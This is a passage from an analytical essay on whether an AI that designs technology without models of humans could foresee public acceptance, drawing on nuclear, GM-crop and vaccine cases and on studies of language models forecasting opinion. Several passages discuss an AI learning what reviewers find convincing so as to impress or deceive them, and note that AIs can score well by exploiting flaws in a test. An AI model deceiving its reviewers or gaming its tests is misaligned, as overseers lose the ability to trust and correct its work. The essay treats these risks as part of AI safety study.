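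The same dispute came up over a pebble-bed reactor proposed by the American utility Exelon. Nuclear Engineering International's *PBMR containment or confinement* reports that antinuclear groups insisted on a traditional leak-tight building, while Dana Powers, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, thought the choice should depend on the technology. The NRC later found that the people involved couldn't agree on what to call the structure. Its staff worked on rules for a "functional containment", which are based on how well a combination of structures and systems contains radioactive material.

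An AI trained on the older codes might conclude that every reactor needs a leak-tight building, and keep recommending one after the rules changed. A more capable system might decide from its own calculations that the building added little to safety, and drop it while regulators or neighbours still insisted on it. To avoid both mistakes, the system would need to know why the rule existed, including the part public attitudes played in it.

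Some rules can't be checked by calculation. Physics can't determine whether French nuclear waste should stay retrievable for 100 years, for 50, or not at all. It also can't determine which harms belong in a risk estimate. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post similarly argued that even supposedly neutral measures of an AI's side effects tend to group states of the world by what people care about. A system trained on the nuclear risk studies that Wynne criticised would inherit their omissions.

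Philosophers of technology have long argued that designs which now look inevitable were once one option among several. A review of Andrew Feenberg's *Between Reason and Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes case studies in which competing versions of a device meant different things to different groups, and the winning version later seemed to be the only sensible one. Feng and Feenberg (2008) urge people who study design to examine that kind of assumption. The argument can go too far, because some designs win by working better, but an AI that had read only about the winning versions would have trouble telling which ones did.

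Chemists have found a related problem in their own data. According to *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, chemists tend to choose familiar conditions and reagents they can easily buy. This is sensible for each chemist, but the published record of reactions then reflects habit as well as chemistry, which makes it less useful for predicting how well a new reaction will work.

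These traces matter more for design than for safety, because a list of marker-free methods is unlikely to teach an AI how to deceive anyone. Such a list also reflects only what scientists and legislators thought the public wanted.

### Would human knowledge have helped?

One reply is that human designers knew a lot about people and still misjudged what the public would accept. Monsanto had marketing staff and customers to talk to, and launched NewLeaf anyway. BASF kept the antibiotic marker in its Amflora potato through years of controversy, then withdrew the potato from Europe. Weinberg's team hoped passive safety would win people over, but the evidence that it does is still weak. If experts who could study public opinion did so badly, an AI without that information might not do much worse.

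But the experts could often learn from their mistakes. Monsanto gave up sterile seed partly because the Rockefeller Foundation's president had explained the objections to it. Simplot saw NewLeaf fail and designed potatoes using only potato genes. A science-only AI could be told that a design had failed, but it could not work out why or predict which other designs would fail for the same reason. Knowledge of people also helped in some cases, such as Zeneca's launch of its clearly labelled tomato paste.

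Another reply is that the AI doesn't need to know what people want, because people can choose its goals and reject its designs. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal depends on this, since someone, or another system without human models, has to turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. They admitted that this is difficult and that precise instructions usually leave out something people care about. An engineer in 1995 would have asked for a potato that resists beetles and is safe to eat, but wouldn't have thought to require that McDonald's be willing to buy it.

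A veto is safer than a vague goal, but it can come late. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf reactor only after builders had finished it. Reviewers also see only the designs the system gives them, so they may reject them all without learning that a small change would have made one acceptable. If developers train the system on these rejections, it will gradually learn what reviewers like, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

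The best reply to this concern is that many scientific tasks, such as estimating a galaxy's distance or speeding up an algorithm, do not depend on public acceptance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples of AI systems that found solutions human experts would probably have missed, including quantum-optics experiments that at first looked impossible and unusual ways of controlling fusion reactors. Ignorance of human habits may be an advantage in such work. According to the collection, an AI can also score well by exploiting flaws in a test, so experts still have to check whether its results are real discoveries.

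This reply covers less of Hubinger's case than it first seems to. Predicting a protein's shape or controlling a fusion reactor better doesn't depend on public acceptance, but patients have to agree to take a medicine based on that prediction, and building a reactor near a town raises public questions. The largest benefits he expected, such as curing major illnesses, would come from products that people have to use, and the COVID-19 vaccines showed how much of that benefit can be lost when people refuse.

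### How much a useful system must know

The most general objection came from another reader of the 2019 post, who argued that a system's usefulness depends on how much it knows about what people want. An AI could behave in many ways, almost none of which anyone would want, and each bit of information about people's wishes halves the possibilities. With 1,024 possible designs, ten perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one. On this argument, the most useful system is the one that collects the most such information and interprets it correctly. But a system that knows so much about what people want has the human model that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

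The argument is stronger for some tasks than others. An AI that designs a turbine blade needs little more than the size, speed and price. An AI that plans a vaccination schedule needs to know how many visits parents will accept, which side effects frighten them and whether they trust the clinic. Reactors and crops are in between, because an AI needs little knowledge of people to make the technical choices, but a good deal to choose which kind to develop.

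This reader also doubted that developers would accept the loss. A company that let its AI learn about people would have a more useful product than one that didn't, so a ban on AI that models people would need either strong international coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest. Another participant replied that the first developers of very advanced AI will have little experience and little time, so they have good reason to begin with a system that does less and is easier to make safe. The two positions are compatible if the restriction is temporary, but the first reader thought a restricted system would struggle to make large changes in the world without knowing how people would respond.

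*AI Safety* (2026) describes an approach that keeps human writing in the training data. Developers of a proposed system, Scientist AI, would label each document with its source and context, so that the system would treat a claim, a request or an attempt to persuade as an observation that somebody wrote it. It could learn that many Europeans objected to marker genes without concluding that the genes were dangerous. It would also learn to predict the effects of an action, but its training wouldn't reward it for bringing those effects about. Because it would know what reviewers find convincing, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about checking its work would remain. Its safety would depend on the training having removed any reason to use that knowledge against reviewers.

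## How people could supply the missing limit

If developers keep knowledge of human attitudes out of an AI that designs technology, people have to supply the limit of public acceptance themselves. They could write it into the task as a list of requirements. They could have the AI produce several designs and then choose one themselves, or ask for a design that engineers can alter if the public turns against it. They could also forecast attitudes separately and keep the forecast away from the AI. A company could combine these methods, but each has a weakness.

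### Writing requirements or choosing among designs

The easiest method to adopt is to write the limits as design requirements, because engineers already work from lists of these. People who know the market and the politics judge what buyers, neighbours and regulators won't accept, then state it in physical terms. For example, a crop might have to contain no DNA from outside the breeders' gene pool, and a waste store might have to keep every package retrievable for 100 years. The AI then searches for the cheapest or safest design that meets the requirements, without needing the reasons for them.

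Translating what people will accept into physical requirements is the hard part. "Nothing that shoppers would find unnatural" is useless to a system with no information about shoppers. A physical requirement can also fail to achieve its purpose. An AI told to keep waste retrievable might design a storage site from which retrieval was possible but ruinously expensive.

Lists also go out of date. Van Der Weij and colleagues object that most methods for building values into technology fix the relevant values, and what they mean, at one point in the design process. A British list written in early 1996, when labelled GM tomato paste was selling well, would probably not have ruled out transgenic ingredients. And because the AI returns only designs that comply with the list, nobody sees how much cheaper or safer an excluded design would have been.

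People could ask the AI for several designs and compare them. Suppose they name three features of a crop that might matter: whether it contains a gene from another species, whether farmers can replant its seed, and whether it makes its own insecticide. The AI would work out the best crop for each of the eight combinations and give its yield, cost and calculated risk. People could then see how avoiding a feature would change these figures and decide whether avoiding it was worth the difference.

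This works only if the labels cover the features people care about. Without human input, a science-only AI would probably label designs by what affects their performance, so an apple with a crab apple gene and one with a bacterial gene might look the same on its list. People therefore have to supply the labels. That takes some foresight, though probably less than writing a list of requirements, because someone who would never have thought to write a requirement may still notice a problem in a concrete design. But ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 combinations, too many for anyone to compare, so people would have to narrow the choice first. The people choosing may also misjudge the public, as McCain may have done when it stopped processing GM potatoes.

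### Designing for values that change

Both methods rely on what people think when they write the list or make the choice. In *Design for value change* (2018), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel pointed out that researchers who study values in design had paid little attention to how those values shift once a technology is in use. He classified these shifts and proposed some technical features for coping with them. Van Der Weij, van de Poel and their co-authors later explained the scheme with examples.

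They distinguish five kinds of value change. A *new value* can emerge, as sustainability did in the 20th century as environmental problems grew. An existing value can *become relevant* to a technology it had not seemed to concern. Health became a consideration for wind turbines after studies linked their noise to problems among people living nearby. Values can change in *priority*, as when car designers began to give pedestrians more weight. A value can change in *meaning*. People now mostly think of privacy as control over data, but Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, felt intrusive at a dinner table even when it wasn't recording. The *specification* of a value, meaning the design requirements people derive from it, can also change. The EU's ban on battery cages for hens gave animal welfare new requirements without necessarily making it more important.

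The scheme helps show which changes a list of requirements could absorb. Someone can update a specification by editing an existing line, but accommodating a new value requires adding a line that nobody has thought of yet.

It covers only part of the acceptance limit, because it concerns values that people have good moral reasons to hold. Parents who came to believe, falsely, that the MMR vaccine causes autism had not changed their values. They still wanted healthy children. A designer who wants people to use a product has to allow for both changed values and false beliefs, though only changed values give a reason to think the old design was wrong.

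Van de Poel proposed three technical features:

- *Adaptability* means that engineers or users can change the product itself. An app with adjustable settings is a simple example.
- *Flexibility in use* means that people can use an unchanged product in different ways, as with a thermostat that they can also set by hand.
- *Robustness* means that a design still works well enough if values change. Designers would write down several sets of values that people might hold and choose the design that does best on average across them, instead of the best one for today's values.

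These features can conflict. Making a product insensitive to outside disturbance may leave fewer parts that anyone can adjust. A sealed waste store, for example, is technically robust because nobody can easily get into it, and France gave up some of that robustness to keep disposal reversible. Some products also offer little to adapt, since a manufacturer can change next year's vaccine but not the one a child has already had.

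Van Der Weij and colleagues also recommend small trials before a wide launch, and monitoring throughout a product's life. One of their tools, ValueMonitor, searches texts for values, including values the texts don't name. To anticipate change, they suggest building scenarios by describing current moral views, imagining the disputes a technology could cause, and then imagining how those disputes might end. Their commentary doesn't test how well these tools predict anything.

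### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a factory to make a food ingredient, and the AI offers three designs. Each would earn €200 million over its life if people accepted it throughout.

Design A uses an engineered microbe and costs €100 million. If shoppers or supermarkets later reject the microbe, the factory can sell only to industrial customers and earns €60 million in total. Design B uses ordinary yeast, which nobody rejects, and costs €120 million. Design C uses the engineered microbe in tanks that also suit yeast. It costs €105 million, and the company can switch it to yeast for another €40 million.

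If *p* is the probability that people reject the microbe, the expected net values in millions of euros are:

- A: 200(1 − *p*) + 60*p* − 100 = 100 − 140*p*
- B: 200 − 120 = 80
- C: 200 − 105 − 40*p* = 95 − 40*p*

| Probability of rejection | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 | 95 | A |
| 5% | 93 | 80 | 93 | A or C |
| 20% | 72 | 80 | 87 | C |
| 37.5% | 47.5 | 80 | 80 | B or C |
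| 50% | 30 | 80 | 75 | B |

Design C leaves the company €5 million worse off than design A if people accept the microbe and €95 million better off if they reject it, so C is a better choice than A once *p* passes 5%. Design B costs €15 million more than C but avoids a €40 million conversion, so B is better than C once *p* passes 37.5%.

An optimiser with no data on attitudes leaves rejection out of its calculation, which is the same as setting *p* at zero, so it picks A. If the true probability of rejection is 20%, that choice costs the company €15 million on average compared with C. At 50%, it costs €50 million compared with B. The difference matters more to a cautious company than these averages suggest, because a rejected A loses €40 million while a rejected C still makes €55 million.

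Designers still have to estimate *p* whether they use a list of requirements or van de Poel's robustness. A requirement that bans engineered microbes leaves only B, which is best only if rejection is fairly likely. A designer who gives equal weight to two sets of values, one that tolerates the microbe and one that doesn't, has in effect set *p* at 50% and will also choose B.

The case for C depends on the conversion working. If it failed half the time, rejection would cost C's owner an average of €110 million instead of €40 million. C would then be worth 95 − 110*p*, and either A or B would be worth more at every value of *p*. StocaMine had roughly this problem, because its storage was reversible in theory but not in practice.

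The company also has to know which feature to make replaceable. Suppose the factory had ten features that people might object to, and making each one replaceable cost €5 million. A design with all ten replaceable would cost €150 million and be worth at most €50 million, which is always less than B. An AI that doesn't know which features have meaning for people would have to make them all replaceable or guess.

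On the other hand, C makes the forecast easier. It is the best choice whenever *p* is between 5% and 37.5%, so the company needs only a rough estimate. If it knew only that *p* was between 0 and 50%, with every value equally likely, it could use the average of 25%, and C would still be the best choice.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of rejection?

In the fourth method, people forecast attitudes separately and use the forecast to choose among the AI's designs. Past forecasts of this kind are too few and too vague to show how often people get them right. Researchers at Lancaster correctly predicted trouble for GM food, but they gave no date or probability. American officials hoped that Novavax's protein vaccine would persuade people who had refused mRNA vaccines, but few of them took it. McCain acted on its own forecast about GM potatoes, so nobody found out whether it was right.

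Polls taken before a launch are more precise, but their results can change quickly. In May 2020, Pew Research Center found that 72% of American adults said they would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine. That fell to 51% in September and rose to 60% in November. About 81% of Americans eventually got a first dose, partly because of mandates. A company that planned production from the September figure would have made far too few doses.

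Language models offer a cheaper kind of forecast. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions, across 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. For each question, the model answered 20 times as a member of each group, and separately estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer. The estimated percentages were closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and the simulated individuals' answers were far too alike. The survey came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the results.

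*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with a simple lookup table, a baseline that many earlier studies lacked. The table predicted each person's answer from what people of the same age, sex, education and so on usually say, while the models answered as that person. On American social attitudes, the best model tied with the table at about 59% correct. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the models got between 17% and 28% right and the table about 39%. The models did much better at estimating how a whole population would divide, at least when asked for percentages.

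They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A company that relied on simulated shoppers could design a product around a political divide that barely exists. There is a real political divide over mRNA vaccines, but a model might make it look much wider than it is.

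Election polling provides a test on one fast-moving subject. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with predictions that nine model configurations had made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, and the median prediction was 10 to 15 points too high. Internet access didn't consistently help. The prompts were simple, so a more careful forecaster might do better.

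*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) might be more useful to a designer. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict what people in 125 countries believed about others' willingness to give money for climate action. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, similar to statistical models, though they were worse in poorer and less connected countries. People generally underestimate this willingness in others. Intermediaries such as supermarkets and ministries also act on guesses about what other people want, so a tool that predicts such errors could warn them that they may be misjudging the people they serve.

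None of this helps much with a product that nobody has heard of. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when Kim and Lee trained a language model on past waves of an American survey, it filled in missing answers well but did worse on questions that pollsters had never asked. The paper also cites more encouraging work on survey experiments, in which researchers vary what people read and compare their answers. Language models predicted the effects of these changes about as well as human forecasters did. Such models might help a company guess whether a word such as "nuclear" or "bacterial" will put people off, an ability close to what a science-only AI lacks.

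### Predicting a change of opinion

The probability of rejection in the worked example depends on how opinion will change, and the models are worse at estimating that. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, collected 10,360 cases in which pollsters had asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six language models estimated the percentage choosing each answer in each year. The researchers measured how far opinion had moved on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.20 on a yes-or-no question means a swing of 20 percentage points. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real result, and kept only the three-quarters of questions that each model seemed to have the most information about.

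| Real shift in opinion | Accurate for both years | Predicted no change at all | Predicted shift as a share of the real one (median, where the model predicted a change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | not reported here | not meaningful |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 60–95% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 38–50% |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 10–33% | 26–40% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure among the six models. In the steadiest cases, where almost nothing had changed, the models also predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time.

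Many of the shifts in the six cases were large enough to fall in the lower half of this table. Among Britons with an opinion, support for GM food fell from 52% in 1996 to 37% in 1999. A model that predicted 38% to 50% of that shift would have forecast a fall of about 6 to 7.5 points, leaving support near 45%. If supermarkets dropped a product once support fell below 40%, the forecast would have stayed above that threshold, and a company relying on it would have chosen design A, as the optimiser did.

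Forecasters could correct for this by assuming that the real shift will be two or three times larger than the predicted one, but only if the models get the direction right. For large shifts, the models got the direction right 94% of the time on family life, but only 45% to 52% of the time on democracy, social inequality and work, which is no better than chance. The category that combines technology with work and the economy was among the least accurate for large shifts. The research didn't cover reactors or crops in particular, but disputes over them are about institutions and economic power as well as safety, so they probably resemble the topics the models predicted poorly.

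In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten measures of national values in 40 countries. For most countries, the models' estimates were close to the latest survey results but lagged them by several years. The models captured part of the change over time and rarely reproduced a reversal. American support for nuclear power has reversed twice since 2010, so a model with this weakness could miss both the fall and the recovery.

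These tests were also easier than real forecasting, because the surveys were already over and the models had probably been trained on text written after many of them. A company choosing a design in 2026 needs to know what the public will accept in 2036.

Better models may not solve this soon. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 small models trained with different amounts of computing power, and then 35 larger ones. They expect most simulations of opinion to improve quickly as models grow, but accuracy rose much more slowly when models had to predict Americans' answers to a 2019 survey from the same people's answers in earlier years. Training a model directly on survey data helps, according to *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025), and the benefit carries over to survey waves it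 wasn't trained on. But the paper leaves open whether such a model can follow opinions as they change.

For now, a language model can give a fair idea of where opinion stands and perhaps which words will cause trouble. But a company can't rely on it to determine whether *p* is 3% or 30%, which is the difference between A and C.

### How much each method would tell the AI

Each method also gives the designing AI some information about people. The main reason to exclude human models was that an AI that understands its reviewers can learn to impress or deceive them. Information about which microbes the public will accept is less dangerous than information about the reviewers, but the two overlap, because reviewers are members of the public and often judge on its behalf.

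The information in the list can be measured in bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. Twenty requirements that each rule a feature in or out carry at most 20 bits, which is very little. As long as the requirements are physical, the AI learns that some features are forbidden but not who forbade them or why. This protection weakens as people make the list more helpful. If they add reasons so that the AI can handle cases the list doesn't cover, they teach it how people think. The AI also gradually learns what its reviewers notice if people revise the list after every rejected design.

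Choosing among eight designs takes three bits of information, none of which need reach the AI if its work ends when it hands over the designs. The AI does learn from the labels which features people consider worth naming. The danger comes from training the AI on the choices. A thousand choices among eight designs could carry up to 3,000 bits about what reviewers prefer, which would recreate much of the problem that leaving out human models was meant to avoid.

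Alterable designs need one more instruction for each feature that people want to be able to replace. The AI can learn from later alterations which features the public rejected, but these might happen only once in ten years. Van Der Weij and colleagues advise continued monitoring and redesign, which would give the AI this information more often and improve the designs.

The AI need not learn anything from a separate forecast if the decision-makers use it only to choose among designs. But they might prefer to give the AI the probabilities so that it could weigh them against cost, as in the worked example. A probability to the nearest percentage point takes less than 7 bits, so a table covering 100 features would hold under 700 bits, about as much as one line of stored text. Even a table that small could be risky, because an AI that already knows a great deal of science could work out from it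 that people distrust foreign genes and invisible hazards, and that would be a crude human model.

If a language model produces the forecast, the company has two AIs, one of which knows a great deal about people. Keeping them apart protects the checks on the designing AI, since the forecaster gains nothing when reviewers approve a design. It doesn't remove the dangers that a system with human models might pose on its own, and the separation fails if the same staff paste the forecaster's explanations into the designing AI's instructions. Van de Poel's research project, described in CORDIS's *Design for changing values*, raises the possibility of an AI that itself traces changes in society's values and adapts to them. That would keep designs up to date but give up the exclusion of human models entirely.

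Developers could limit the build-up by starting each project with a fresh copy of the designing AI, without anything it had learned from earlier lists and choices. But it would also lose what it had learned from failures. Simplot learned from one rejected potato to avoid genes from other species. An AI that started afresh each time would keep proposing the bacterial gene, and people would have to remember to rule it out.
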